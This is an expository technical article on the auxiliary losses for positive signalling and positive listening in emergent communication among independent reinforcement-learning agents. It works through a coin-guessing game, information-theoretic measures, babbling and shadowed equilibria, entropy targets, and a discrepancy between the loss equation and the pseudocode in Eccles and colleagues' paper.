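# Positive signalling and positive listening losses in emergent communication

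## Learning agents, messages and the two halves of communication

Emergent communication is a field of machine learning that studies whether several agents develop a language when researchers give them a channel for sending signals but no language to use on it. The agents are usually neural networks, and they learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned it. In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) use the word "emergent" because the symbols have no meaning or rules of use when a simulation begins, and any meaning they acquire comes from playing the game.

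Learning agents often develop no language. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) proposed encouraging communication with two *auxiliary losses*, terms that a designer adds to an agent's training objective alongside the task reward. One favours a sender whose messages carry information, and the other favours a receiver whose behaviour depends on the messages it receives. Both losses grew out of a pair of definitions that other researchers had written a few months earlier to check whether trained agents were communicating at all.

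### A game with a channel

The setting is a *partially observable Markov game*. At each time step, each agent observes part of the world's state and receives the messages that the other agents sent on the previous step. It then chooses an action and a message. Its *action policy* assigns a probability to each available action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far, and its *message policy* does the same for a small set of symbols. Actions determine the reward and the world's next state, and messages affect these only by influencing other agents' actions.

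Eccles and colleagues give all agents the same reward r at every step, so no agent can gain at another's expense. Each agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. Although the agents share this objective, they learn separately, each adjusting its own two policies from its own experience.

In a small example game, a fair coin lands heads or tails. The speaker, the agent that sends messages, sees the coin and sends one of two symbols, A or B. The listener, the agent that receives the message and acts, cannot see the coin and must guess heads, guess tails, or pass. A right guess earns both agents 1 point, a wrong guess loses them 2 points each, and a pass scores 0. Without information about the coin, a guess scores −½ on average (½ × 1 − ½ × 2), so the listener does best to pass every time. With a reliable speaker, it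 can earn 1 point a round.

A *protocol* is the learned mapping from situations to messages and from messages to actions. In this game, "A for heads, B for tails" would work as well as the reverse. Economists call messages like these *cheap talk*. Lazaridou and Baroni list its three defining properties: sending a message carries no penalty, it does not commit the sender to any later action, and nothing guarantees that it is true. When the agents share a reward, the lack of a guarantee is harmless, because a speaker that misleads its listener loses the same points.

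### Two ways to learn what to send

Most work in this field trains agents with *policy gradients*. The agent samples an action from its policy and receives a reward, and training then shifts the network's parameters to make that action more probable if the reward was good and less probable if it was bad. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives the direction of the shift as the expected value of ∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s, a). Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and Q(s, a) estimates the reward that a brings. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, uses the reward actually received in place of Q.

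Suppose the coin shows heads and, by chance, the speaker sends A and the listener guesses heads. Both receive 1 point. The speaker becomes a little more likely to send A after heads, and the listener becomes a little more likely to guess heads after A. If the coin had shown tails, the same guess would have made the listener less likely to guess heads after A, and the change would have been twice as large. Neither agent receives any information about why it won or lost.

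This approach treats a message as another kind of action, learned only from reward. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, named it *reinforced inter-agent learning*, or RIAL. Their version used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total reward to expect from each action and each message, and the agent picks the option with the highest estimate except for an occasional random choice. Eccles and colleagues kept the name and the channel but trained their agents with policy gradients instead.

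Foerster and colleagues also proposed an alternative, *differentiable inter-agent learning* (DIAL). During training, a DIAL speaker's network outputs a real number instead of choosing a symbol. The channel adds random noise to the number, squashes the result into the range between 0 and 1, and passes it to the listener's network. When the listener's estimate of its reward is wrong, the training algorithm traces the error back through the listener's network and the channel into the speaker's network. The resulting gradient gives the direction in which to change the message to reduce the listener's error, rather than only indicating whether the message was good. After training, the channel rounds each number to 0 or 1, so the agents exchange discrete symbols.

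The difference affected performance. In one test, based on a riddle, a warden takes randomly chosen prisoners one at a time into a room with a light switch. The prisoners can communicate only through the switch and must announce when all of them have been in the room. With three agents, every variant learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents with no communication channel. In a harder task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. DIAL agents learned an optimal policy if they shared one set of parameters, but RIAL agents failed to learn.

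So why persist with RIAL? Because a gradient that crosses the channel makes the agents parts of one machine. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a continuous message is in effect one more layer of a single large network that contains both agents, and that it gives each of them access to the other's internal states. A discrete symbol blocks that route. Each RIAL agent sees the other as a feature of its environment, much as people do, and has to learn from what the other does. Agents trained in this way, on their own experience alone and with no gradients or parameters passing between them, are *independent learners*. (Foerster and colleagues also ran a form of RIAL in which all agents share one network. It learns faster, but its agents are not independent.)

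Training agents independently is now less common. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), a review of 29 publications, describes the most common approach as *centralised training with decentralised execution*, in which agents may use global information while they learn but act alone afterwards. This is probably sensible where a designer controls every agent and can train them together. The two auxiliary losses are for the other cases, where agents cannot access one another's internals or the researcher wants to know whether a language can arise without such access.

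### Measuring what a message carries

To reward a message for carrying information, we need to measure how much it carries. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) develops the standard quantities using an example in which Alice sends letters to Bob over a noisy telephone line. The coin game illustrates them equally well. Witten uses base-2 logarithms, which give information in bits. The figures below use natural logarithms, which give it in *nats*. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

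*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a message M that takes the value m with probability p(m), it is

H(M) = −Σ p(m) ln p(m).

If the speaker sends A and B equally often, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for two symbols. The entropy falls to 0.325 nats if the speaker sends A nine times in ten, and to zero if it always sends A.

*Conditional entropy*, H(M|C), is the average uncertainty about the message M that remains once one knows the coin flip C. Suppose a slightly unreliable speaker sends A on nine heads out of ten and B on nine tails out of ten. Whichever way the coin falls, one symbol has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the conditional entropy is 0.325 nats.

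*Mutual information* is the difference between the two, the amount by which knowing the coin reduces uncertainty about the message:

I(M; C) = H(M) − H(M|C).

For the unreliable speaker, this difference is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. The measure is symmetric, so a listener that hears the message learns 0.368 nats about the coin. A speaker scores zero if it chooses messages at random, which makes both entropies 0.693, or if it always sends A, which makes both entropies zero. It scores high when its messages vary across situations but are consistent within each one.

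The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Let P be the speaker's message probabilities after heads, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and let Q be its probabilities over all rounds, 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is then 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.368. This matches the mutual information, which is the average divergence between what the speaker does in a particular situation and what it does overall. Unlike mutual information, the divergence depends on the order of its terms, and swapping P and Q gives 0.511. The same formula measures how much a message changes a listener's behaviour when P is the listener's action probabilities after the message and Q is its probabilities without one.

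None of these quantities depends on reward. A speaker would still score 0.368 nats if it swapped its two symbols, or if it reported just as reliably on a second coin that nobody had to guess.

### From a test to a training objective

By 2019 researchers had trained many pairs of agents but had no agreed way to tell whether the agents were communicating. They usually relied on evidence that adding a communication channel raised the reward. Lowe and colleagues thought this too coarse for games in which agents also act on the world, because one algorithm may beat another simply because its agents act better. They proposed to examine separately whether one agent sends a signal that is related to something and whether another agent responds to that signal, since communication requires both.

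An agent shows *positive signalling*, in their definition, if the sequence of messages that it sends over an episode is statistically dependent on the sequence of its observations or on the sequence of its actions. The "or" matters, since a message may report what the agent has seen or announce what it is about to do. An agent shows *positive listening* if there is at least one message m from another agent for which

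‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0,

where π(o, m) is the agent's policy when it observes o and receives m, π(o, 0) is its policy with a vector of zeros in place of the message, and the bars denote a distance between the courses of behaviour that the two would lead to. Signalling is a correlation, which one can establish by watching. Listening is a causal effect, and to establish it one has to change the message and see what the listener does.

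Lowe and colleagues call these definitions very loose, and say that most agents with a channel will satisfy them to some degree. They therefore needed metrics for how far an agent satisfies them. For signalling they examined *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which they took from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018). For listening they proposed the *causal influence of communication*, or CIC, which measures how much the listener's action probabilities change when an experimenter changes the message. They used both metrics to examine agents, mainly to expose a failure in which messages predicted the sender's actions but the other agent ignored them.

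Researchers still use the two definitions this way. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives them as the criteria for whether a protocol has emerged. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies them to a frozen model in a game where three predators hunt prey on a grid. In one recorded episode, an agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message. On the next step, a second agent, which is blind by design, reverses direction and heads towards the prey.

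Eccles and colleagues used the same two ideas as training objectives. They credit the measures to Lowe and colleagues, who they say had used them for inspection. The speaker's loss favours high mutual information between the speaker's messages and its history, and the listener's loss favours actions that differ from those it would take without the messages. They drew partly on the philosopher Paul Grice, who had described conversation as an exchange between a speaker who tries to be informative and relevant and a listener who assumes the speaker is doing so. Jaques and colleagues had already used causal influence as a reward, but gave it to the speaker for influencing the listener's actions. Eccles and colleagues instead train the listener itself to respond.

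The coin game shows the risk of turning a test for communication into an objective. When the unreliable speaker is paired with a listener that guesses heads on A and tails on B, the two earn 0.7 points a round. If the listener does the opposite and the speaker stays the same, the pair loses 1.7 points a round, when it could have scored zero by passing. The messages still carry 0.368 nats, and the listener depends on them just as heavily. Used as a test, positive signalling and positive listening would correctly detect that information is passing through the channel, but used as an objective, they would reward both pairs equally.

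Eccles and colleagues wrote that most policies which signal and listen as strongly as the two losses require earn little reward. They meant the losses only to get agents using the channel, so that the task reward could then lead them to a useful protocol. Lowe and colleagues had warned that metrics of this sort "may be exploitable", and an agent in training is very good at exploiting whatever it is rewarded for. What do agents gain and lose when training directly rewards a sign of communication?

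## Why independent learners often leave the channel unused

Without auxiliary losses, agents learn only from the task reward, and early in training neither the speaker nor the listener gets more of it by using the channel. The speaker's messages are close to random, so the listener gains nothing by attending to them. Because the listener's actions do not depend on the messages, the speaker gets the same reward whatever it sends. Eccles and colleagues call this a *joint exploration problem*, because the speaker has to learn to send informative messages at about the same time as the listener learns to act on them.

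Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, express both halves as equations. Let z be the fact that only the speaker can see, and U(a|z) the reward for action a when z holds. A listener that has received message m can expect action a to earn

Σ P(z|m) U(a|z), summed over z.

If the speaker is random, P(z|m) equals P(z) and the message drops out. A speaker that has seen z can expect message m to earn

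Σ π(a|m) U(a|z), summed over a,

where π(a|m) is the probability that the listener responds to m with a. If the listener acts at random, this probability is the same for every m, and the message drops out again.

Real networks never start out exactly random, so the outcome depends on whether a small departure from randomness grows or dies away. In the coin game, that depends on whether the listener is allowed to pass.

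### The coin game without a pass

Take the coin game with simpler payoffs than before. A right guess earns both agents 1 point, a wrong guess earns nothing, and for now the listener has to guess. Call the speaker truthful when it sends A for heads and B for tails, and say that the listener follows when it guesses heads on A and tails on B. Let the speaker be truthful with probability ½ + e and the listener follow with probability ½ + d. The guess is right if both of these happen or neither does, so the expected reward is

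(½ + e)(½ + d) + (½ − e)(½ − d) = ½ + 2ed.

When e and d are both zero, the agents are in a *babbling equilibrium*. The messages carry no information, and the listener ignores them. Neither agent gains by changing alone, because the reward is ½ whenever either e or d is zero.

This equilibrium is a saddle point, from which the reward rises in some directions and falls in others. The reward changes with e at the rate 2d and with d at the rate 2e. If both start slightly above zero, each agent's deviation gives the other a reason to increase its own, until the speaker is always truthful and the listener always follows. If both start slightly below zero, the agents arrive at the reversed code. They return to babbling only if e = −d exactly, and the noise in training would upset that balance.

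Agents can still take a long time to start using the channel. If e is 0.01, following the message wins 51% of rounds instead of 50%, and the listener must play about 2,500 rounds before the random error in its average reward shrinks to the size of that advantage. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, saw a long stall of this kind when they trained simulated robots to communicate. The speaker effectively used a single symbol for roughly the first 2 million steps. A channel that seemed to have failed, with a success rate of 0.38, reached 0.98 by 13 million steps.

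### What the pass changes

Suppose the listener can also pass, which gives both agents a reward of 0.6. With a random speaker, guessing earns ½, so the listener should pass. If the speaker is truthful with probability ½ + e, a listener that always follows it earns ½ + e, which beats passing only when e exceeds 0.1. A speaker that is truthful 59% of the time therefore sends real information, but the listener is right to ignore it. Once the listener always passes, both agents earn 0.6 whatever the speaker sends, so the speaker has no gradient that would train it to be truthful more than 60% of the time.

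At the start of training the listener passes only some of the time. If it passes with probability q, the expected reward is

0.6q + (1 − q)(½ + 2ed).

Guessing beats passing only if ed exceeds 0.05. If the agents improve at the same rate, the speaker has to be truthful, and the listener has to follow the message, about 72% of the time. The speaker's gradient is 2(1 − q)d, which shrinks as the listener learns to pass. When q reaches 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be if the listener had to guess. The outcome therefore depends on whether the agents learn to communicate before the listener learns to pass, which it can do alone. Random exploration by the listener does not help the speaker, because a random guess is right half the time whatever the message is.

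Eccles and colleagues make the general argument that if a task has a single, deterministic best policy without communication, the listener should ignore messages from any speaker sufficiently close to random. The best action then beats every other by some margin, and a message that barely shifts the odds cannot close it. When the listener has to guess the coin, heads and tails are equally good without a message, so even slight information makes one the better guess.

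Cope and McBurney prove a similar result for a game in which the speaker can either signal, which earns nothing directly, or take a safe option worth u. The team earns 1 more if the listener correctly names z, which takes one of |Z| equally likely values. The best team that never communicates earns α = u + 1/|Z|. Perfect communication earns 1, so it is the best strategy whenever α is below 1. But an optimiser choosing between the best silent pair and a communicating pair will pick the second only if its listener is right more than a fraction α of the time when the speaker signals. With two values and u = 0.1, that threshold is 0.6, the same as in the coin game. A second theorem covers the worst silent pair, a speaker that always signals and a listener that guesses at random. Any improvement in accuracy beats that pair, so the obstacle to communication in this model is that the agents have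 already learned to do well without it.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that adding messages that don't directly affect payoffs to a game always leaves a babbling equilibrium. It concludes that a training run with a useless channel has converged to the wrong equilibrium, and that fixing this requires a way of selecting equilibria rather than a better optimiser. This explanation fits the coin game with a pass, but it fits less well when there is no pass, because ordinary learning then moves away from babbling even though babbling is still an equilibrium.

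### Entropy bonuses

Designers often add an *entropy bonus* to an agent's objective, a small reward for keeping its choices random so that it continues to explore. Eccles and colleagues warn that such a bonus on messages makes the deadlock worse, because it rewards the speaker for sending random messages, which the listener is right to ignore.

In the coin game, the entropy of the speaker's message given the coin is about ln 2 − 2e² when e is small, so an entropy bonus with weight β pulls e back towards zero at the rate 4βe. If the listener always passes, nothing opposes this pull, so a bonus of any size draws back a policy that might otherwise have drifted past e = 0.1 by chance. If the listener has to guess, e and d reinforce each other, which opposes the pull. When both agents receive the bonus, their deviations grow at the rate 2 − 4β, so babbling becomes stable only if β exceeds ½.

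Evolutionary game theory has a parallel. Skyrms's *Signals* describes Hofbauer and Huttegger's model of two evolving populations, senders and receivers. Without mutation, the model has a line of equilibria in which signals do not distinguish between situations. If a fraction of each generation, however small, mutates to all types with equal probability, the line collapses to a single point. The coin game with a pass has a similar line, where the listener passes and e is anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The entropy bonus reduces this line to e = 0.

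Other pressures towards uniform behaviour can have the same effect. In *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, Villanger and Bojesen (2023) found that agents using discrete messages never converged if training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters. They suspect that the decay overwhelmed the weak early correlations that communication develops from.

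### Shadowed equilibria

Coordination researchers had already found this problem in games without messages, where they call it a *shadowed equilibrium*. In Claus and Boutilier's *climbing game*, two agents each choose a, b or c without seeing the other's choice. Both earn 11 if they both choose a, but lose 30 if one chooses a and the other b, and get nothing if one chooses a and the other c. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, calculate each action's average payoff against a partner that chooses at random: −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. The agent therefore learns to choose c, although both agents would earn the most by choosing a. Even with carefully tuned exploration, independent Q-learners reached the best joint choice in only 16% of 500 trials.

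Matignon and colleagues credit the term to a 2007 paper by Fulda and Ventura, *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, but that paper uses *action shadowing* instead. A Q-learner keeps one value for each of its own actions, but its reward depends on what all the agents do. Each value therefore averages the rewards of different joint actions, so an action that would be excellent with a cooperating partner can look poor.

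The formal definition of a shadowed equilibrium comes from Matignon and colleagues, who say it is close to a concept from Panait and colleagues (2008). A joint policy shadows an equilibrium if one agent's deviation from the equilibrium can give a lower reward than any single agent's deviation from the joint policy. In the coin game, a speaker that abandons a perfect protocol and always lies reduces the reward to 0. When the speaker is random and the listener passes, the lowest reward either can cause by changing alone is ½, so this policy of not communicating shadows the communicating equilibrium.

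By the same calculation, however, babbling also shadows communication when the listener has to guess, yet learners in that game escape babbling. The definition identifies games where failed coordination lowers payoffs, but learners don't always get stuck in them. Comparing the expected payoffs of the listener's actions when the speaker is random distinguishes the two coin games better. Passing then earns 0.1 more than guessing, but without the option to pass, all actions earn the same.

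Villanger and Bojesen seem to mean something like this when they write that their game Sequence Guess "cannot suffer from shadowed equilibria". One agent knows a hidden sequence of letters and sends messages to help another guess it. Without messages, no policy does significantly better than random, and the best expected return is about 0.11, compared with 1 for perfect play. In their other game, Negotiation, two agents divide goods without seeing how much the other values them, and can reach about 0.92 without messages. They assert that shadowed equilibria and unused channels are connected, but they do not test this.

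The usual remedies from the coordination literature are of limited use here. One is optimism, in which an agent remembers only the best reward that each action has ever brought, and so ignores failures that its partner may have caused. This solved the climbing game in every trial with fixed rewards, but in only 7% of trials when some rewards were random. The coin is also random, so an optimistic listener would eventually win with each guess after each message, and would then value every guess at 1 point, whether or not the message carried information. Another remedy is a centralised critic, which uses information from all agents to judge each one's actions during training. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents with such a critic still fell into the climbing game's trap, because the critic had the information about the best joint action but the individual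 agents could not use it.

### Does the account fit trained agents?

Chauhan and Bera provide the closest test. In their tasks, one robot sees which of four values a hidden variable takes, and its partner has to act on it. In one task, an aerial robot sees where the goal is and a ground vehicle has to drive there. A learned channel raised the success rate from 0% to 98%. In another, two arms hold one bar and only one arm has access to the target. Teams without a channel already succeeded 49.4% of the time, and a learned channel raised this only to 56.2%, which was not a statistically significant difference over 25 runs. A hand-programmed speaker with the same four symbols reached 93.6%. This is the pattern we would expect from the coin game, although the two tasks also differ in their robots and physics.

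They then restarted the learned speaker with a listener that had trained alongside the programmed speaker, and success rose to 0.857. They conclude that the agents could represent and maintain a good protocol but could not discover one, which they present as support for the joint exploration account. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the new runs also inherited both robots' motor skills and had twice the training. The agents using the main learned channel were also not independent learners, because it passed gradients between them. RIAL agents reached 0.691 on the same task, significantly better than silence but well below the programmed speaker.

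The saddle argument does not explain one of the experiments by Eccles and colleagues as well. A speaker and a listener each see a handwritten digit, and the listener must name the sum. The listener's own digit leaves ten roughly equally likely answers, so no silent policy does much better than the others, and the saddle argument suggests that the agents should escape babbling. Yet unaided pairs never did. The weak gradient near babbling is probably enough to stop learners in practice, even without an attractive safe option.

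### Giving one agent a reason to go first

To break the deadlock, something other than the task reward has to make one agent use the channel before the other does. Cope and McBurney calculate how much this helps in an evolving population. If the listener already responds differently to each signal, one right mutation in the speaker is enough. If the listener acts at random, both agents need the right mutation at once. With two possible guesses and a mutation probability of 0.01, this double mutation is at least 200 times less likely than the single one.

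One remedy is to let the environment signal first. In a grid world where two agents must meet at a resource to collect it, the resources sometimes emit signals that reveal their location. An agent gains by responding to these signals, which gives its partner a reason to imitate them. Over ten runs per setting, agents that could imitate one of the five resource signals earned an average reward of 11.90, with far less variation than agents that could imitate none, which averaged 9.84. Agents that could imitate all five averaged only 8.51, perhaps because listeners could not tell imitations from real signals.

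Eccles and colleagues instead change what the agents optimise. They track the deadlock by how much reward the best possible listener could gain from the channel, given the current speaker, and how much the best possible speaker could gain, given the current listener. In the coin game with a pass, the listener's potential gain is zero until the speaker is truthful more than 60% of the time (or less than 40%, since a speaker that usually lies is just as informative). The speaker's potential gain is (1 − q)|d|, which is zero if the listener always passes or ignores the messages. A loss on one agent has to raise the other agent's potential gain.

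The first agent to use the channel does not have to use it correctly. If the listener guesses tails on A and heads on B, the speaker has a clear reason to adopt the reversed code, and both then earn 1 point a round. But the two losses must overcome different incentives. While the listener always passes, the task reward does not depend on what the speaker sends, so a loss on the speaker only has to outweigh an entropy bonus. The listener must still guess occasionally to discover that the messages have become useful, so random exploration is worth keeping in its actions even though it is harmful in the messages. A loss on the listener works against the task reward from the start, because guessing on random messages earns 0.1 points a round less than passing, and the loss must outweigh this difference until the speaker has learned.

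## The speaker's loss: messages that differ between situations

The speaker's loss favours sending different messages in different situations, whether or not the listener pays attention. Eccles and colleagues measure this as the mutual information between the speaker's message and its *trajectory*, which is everything the speaker has observed, received and done so far in the episode. They use the trajectory because a speaker with a memory can report something it saw many steps earlier.

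### Two entropies

Let π(m|x) be the probability that a speaker with trajectory x sends message m, and let π̄(m) be the average of this probability over all trajectories, weighted by how often each occurs. The overall uncertainty about the message is the entropy of π̄, and the uncertainty that remains once the trajectory is known is the average entropy of the speaker's individual choices. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

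I(m; x) = H(π̄) − E[H(π(·|x))],

where E is the average over trajectories. With k symbols it can be at most ln k, which a speaker reaches by using all of them equally often overall while leaving nothing to chance in any one situation.

### Estimating the information from a batch

The speaker can estimate both entropies from its own experience:

1. The agents play a batch of B episodes, each T steps long, with their current policies.
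2. At every step the speaker's network outputs a probability for each symbol, including the ones it does not send. The algorithm computes the entropy of this distribution exactly.
3. It averages the distributions over all T × B steps, which gives an estimate of π̄.
4. It computes the entropy of that average and subtracts the mean of the entropies from step 2.

The result is a smooth function of the speaker's probabilities, so training can use its gradient directly, without waiting for a reward. The calculation doesn't use the listener's network, so the agents remain independent learners.

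The estimate of the average policy depends on which situations the batch contains. If the speaker that reports the coin correctly 90% of the time sees three heads and one tail in a batch of four rounds, the estimated average is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, with an entropy of 0.611 nats. The estimated information is then 0.611 − 0.325 = 0.286 nats, below the true value of 0.368. If all four rounds come up heads, the estimate is zero. Because entropy is concave, such sampling errors lower the estimate on average. With 32 rounds, the batch size that Eccles and colleagues used for their digit task, the average shortfall in the coin game is only about 0.01 nats, but it grows with the number of symbols in use.

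### Why maximising it directly failed

When Eccles and colleagues added this mutual information to the training objective, the agents reached poor solutions. They offer two hypotheses about the cause.

One problem is that the loss can stop an almost deterministic speaker from switching to a better symbol. If a speaker with two symbols sends A with probability p, its entropy changes with p at the rate ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit in size as p approaches 1. The network outputs a score for each symbol, and p changes with the gap between the scores at the rate p(1 − p). The gradients of the entropy and the task reward both contain this factor, which shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. Both gradients therefore vanish as p approaches 1, but the ratio of the entropy gradient to the reward gradient grows without limit. Suppose the mutual information has a weight of 0.1 and the speaker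 uses its two symbols equally often overall. If it sends A more than 99.995% of the time after heads, training will push it further towards A even when B would earn a full point more.

The other hypothesis concerns switching from one symbol to another. Villanger and Bojesen point out that a speaker that gradually changes its most likely message must pass through a moment when the old and new messages are equally likely. Neither can then have a probability above ½, so the entropy at that moment is at least ln 2. Policies with entropy below ln 2 therefore form separate regions, one for each most likely symbol, and an objective that keeps lowering the entropy keeps the speaker in the region where it started. In the coin game, a speaker that reverses a perfect code must pass through a stage at which its messages carry no information, with the mutual information falling from 0.693 nats to zero.

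The positive signalling loss alone does not determine which symbols the speaker should use for which situations. If the speaker settles early on a grouping that is useless for the task, such as one symbol for two situations that call for different actions, the task reward must be able to change that grouping.

### A target for the randomness

The repair was to stop asking for the lowest possible entropy in each situation and to ask for a particular value instead. The speaker's loss is

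L = −λH(π̄) + E[(H(π(·|x)) − H_target)²],

where λ is a weight and H_target is the *target entropy*, the amount of randomness that each message choice should keep. The speaker still does best by using all its symbols equally often, but a choice that is too predictable now raises the loss just as one that is too random does. A nearly deterministic speaker gets a push back towards trying other symbols, and near the target the gradient is small.

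Eccles and colleagues typically set the target at about half the maximum entropy. In their gridworld, Treasure Hunt, which has five symbols and a maximum of 1.61 nats, they used 0.8. For the digit task, which has 20 symbols and a maximum of 3.00 nats, they used 1.0, about a third of the maximum.

The paper says the policies that minimise the loss form a connected space "for suitable choices" of the target. The argument about switching symbols implies that a suitable target is at least ln 2 (0.693 nats), since a speaker with a lower target can't change its favourite symbol without departing from it. A target of half the maximum entropy meets this threshold with four symbols, but not with two or three. Both of the paper's final settings are high enough.

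They also report that results were not very sensitive to the target. In Treasure Hunt they tried 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. The lowest leaves the islands separate, and the highest is so close to the maximum that a speaker that met it exactly could convey at most 0.01 nats. If the low sensitivity extends over this whole range, the precise amount of randomness matters less than the argument for the target suggests, perhaps because the task reward drives most of the learning once the agents start using the channel.

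### The coin game under the loss

With two symbols, half the maximum entropy is 0.347 nats. Setting λ to 3, the value that Eccles and colleagues used, gives these losses for four speakers (lower is better):

| Speaker | Entropy of average message | Entropy of each choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages | 0.693 | 0.693 | −1.96 |
| Deterministic code: A for heads, B for tails | 0.693 | 0 | −1.96 |
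| Constant message: always A | 0 | 0 | +0.12 |
| 89/11 code: the right symbol 89% of the time | 0.693 | 0.347 | −2.08 |

The loss is the same for a perfect code and for noise, because both miss the target by 0.347, in opposite directions. It is lowest for a speaker that is truthful 89% of the time and conveys half of what the channel could carry. In the version of the game where a pass earns 0.6, this is enough to start communication, since a listener gains by following any speaker that is truthful more than 60% of the time. The task reward can then push the speaker to full reliability. When the listener follows the messages, a speaker that moves from 89% reliability to 100% earns both agents another 0.11 points a round. Its loss rises by 0.12, but the digit experiments gave the loss a weight of 0.1, so the weighted increase is only 0.012.

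A constant message scores 2.08 worse than random messages, while the best code scores only 0.12 better. With these settings, the loss therefore mostly prevents the speaker from settling on a single symbol, and only weakly pushes a random speaker towards informative messages.

The loss pushes the speaker away from randomness more strongly the further it has already strayed. If the speaker is truthful with probability ½ + e, the loss increases e at a rate of about 2.8e times its weight. An exactly random speaker therefore receives no push, and small chance deviations determine which of the two codes it adopts. An entropy bonus of weight β reduces e at a rate of 4βe, so if the loss has a weight of 0.1, a bonus weight above about 0.07 would cancel the push. Eccles and colleagues removed the bonus on messages from the digit runs that used the speaker's loss, but kept one of 0.03 in the runs without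 that loss.

The entropy target applies to each situation separately. A speaker that always sends A after heads and picks at random after tails has an average entropy equal to the target, 0.347, but it misses the target in both situations and scores −1.57.

With only two symbols, the target does not connect the separate regions of low loss. A speaker that switches from the 89/11 code to its reverse still has to pass through random messages, but the loss rises by only 0.12 along the way. Direct maximisation at the same weight would put a barrier of 0.693 between a perfect code and its reverse.

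### Where the equation and the algorithm disagree

The 2019 paper gives the loss both as an equation (its Equation 3, which the coin game above follows) and as pseudocode (its Algorithm 1). The two do not match, so anyone implementing the loss has to choose between them.

The equation multiplies the entropy of the average message by λ, but the pseudocode multiplies the squared distance to the target by λ. With λ = 3, the squared distance has nine times as much weight relative to the entropy in the pseudocode as in the equation.

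If λ multiplies the squared distance in the coin game, a speaker that sends A 79% of the time whichever way the coin falls is at a local minimum. It scores −0.43, and every small change makes its score worse, even though the 89/11 code would score −0.69. The equation's version has no such local minimum. The problem is specific to two symbols, because a speaker with three or more can leave the minimum by favouring different symbols in different situations while keeping the entropy of each choice almost constant. Villanger and Bojesen also multiply the squared distance by the weight, but they set the weight to 1, which makes the two versions the same.

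The pseudocode also omits the minus sign from both entropies. This is harmless for the average message, because adding a negative entropy to the loss rewards variety. But in the squared term it replaces H − H_target with −H − H_target, whose square is smallest when H is zero. Code that followed the pseudocode would therefore train every message choice to be deterministic, which the target was supposed to prevent. With λ = 3, it would also give a constant message a lower loss (0.36) than the 89/11 code (0.75).

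The equation and the pseudocode also have a smaller difference in scale, since the equation averages over time steps and the pseudocode sums over them. The reported settings are not enough to tell which version the experiments used. For the digit task, the paper lists a loss weight of 0.1 and a λ of 3, which multiply to 0.3, but the search it describes covered products only up to 0.1. The safest choice is probably to use the equation and compute the entropies in the usual way.

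### Information about the speaker's next action

Speaker consistency, the metric that Lowe and colleagues examined, applies mutual information to the speaker's message m and its own next action a instead of its trajectory:

SC = Σ p(a, m) ln[p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

with the sum over all pairs of actions and messages. They estimate the probabilities by counting how often each pair occurs across many episodes. The score lies between zero and the smaller of the two entropies, H(a) and H(m). *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) uses that upper limit to put messages of different sizes on a common scale. *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (2020) divides by the average of the two entropies.

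Researchers use the term "speaker consistency" in different ways. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, uses it both for formulas that relate message and trajectory and for formulas that relate message and action. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses it for the geometric similarity between messages that agents send about the same type of event. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict a speaker's action from its message instead of using the formula, and treats higher accuracy as stronger signalling. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

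The quantity that Eccles and colleagues train on is the information about the trajectory. In their setting it is never smaller than speaker consistency. The speaker there draws its message and its action separately, each from a distribution that depends only on the trajectory x. Together, x and a provide this much information about m:

I(m; x) + I(m; a|x).

The last term is the extra information in the action once x is fixed, and separate draws make it zero. Counting the same total in the other order gives

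I(m; a) + I(m; x|a).

Neither term can be negative, so I(m; a) cannot exceed I(m; x).

Suppose the speaker in the coin game still reports the coin correctly 90% of the time, but also pulls a lever, choosing left with probability 0.9 after heads and right with probability 0.9 after tails. Its messages carry 0.368 nats of information about the coin. They match the lever in 82% of rounds, so they carry only 0.222 nats about the lever.

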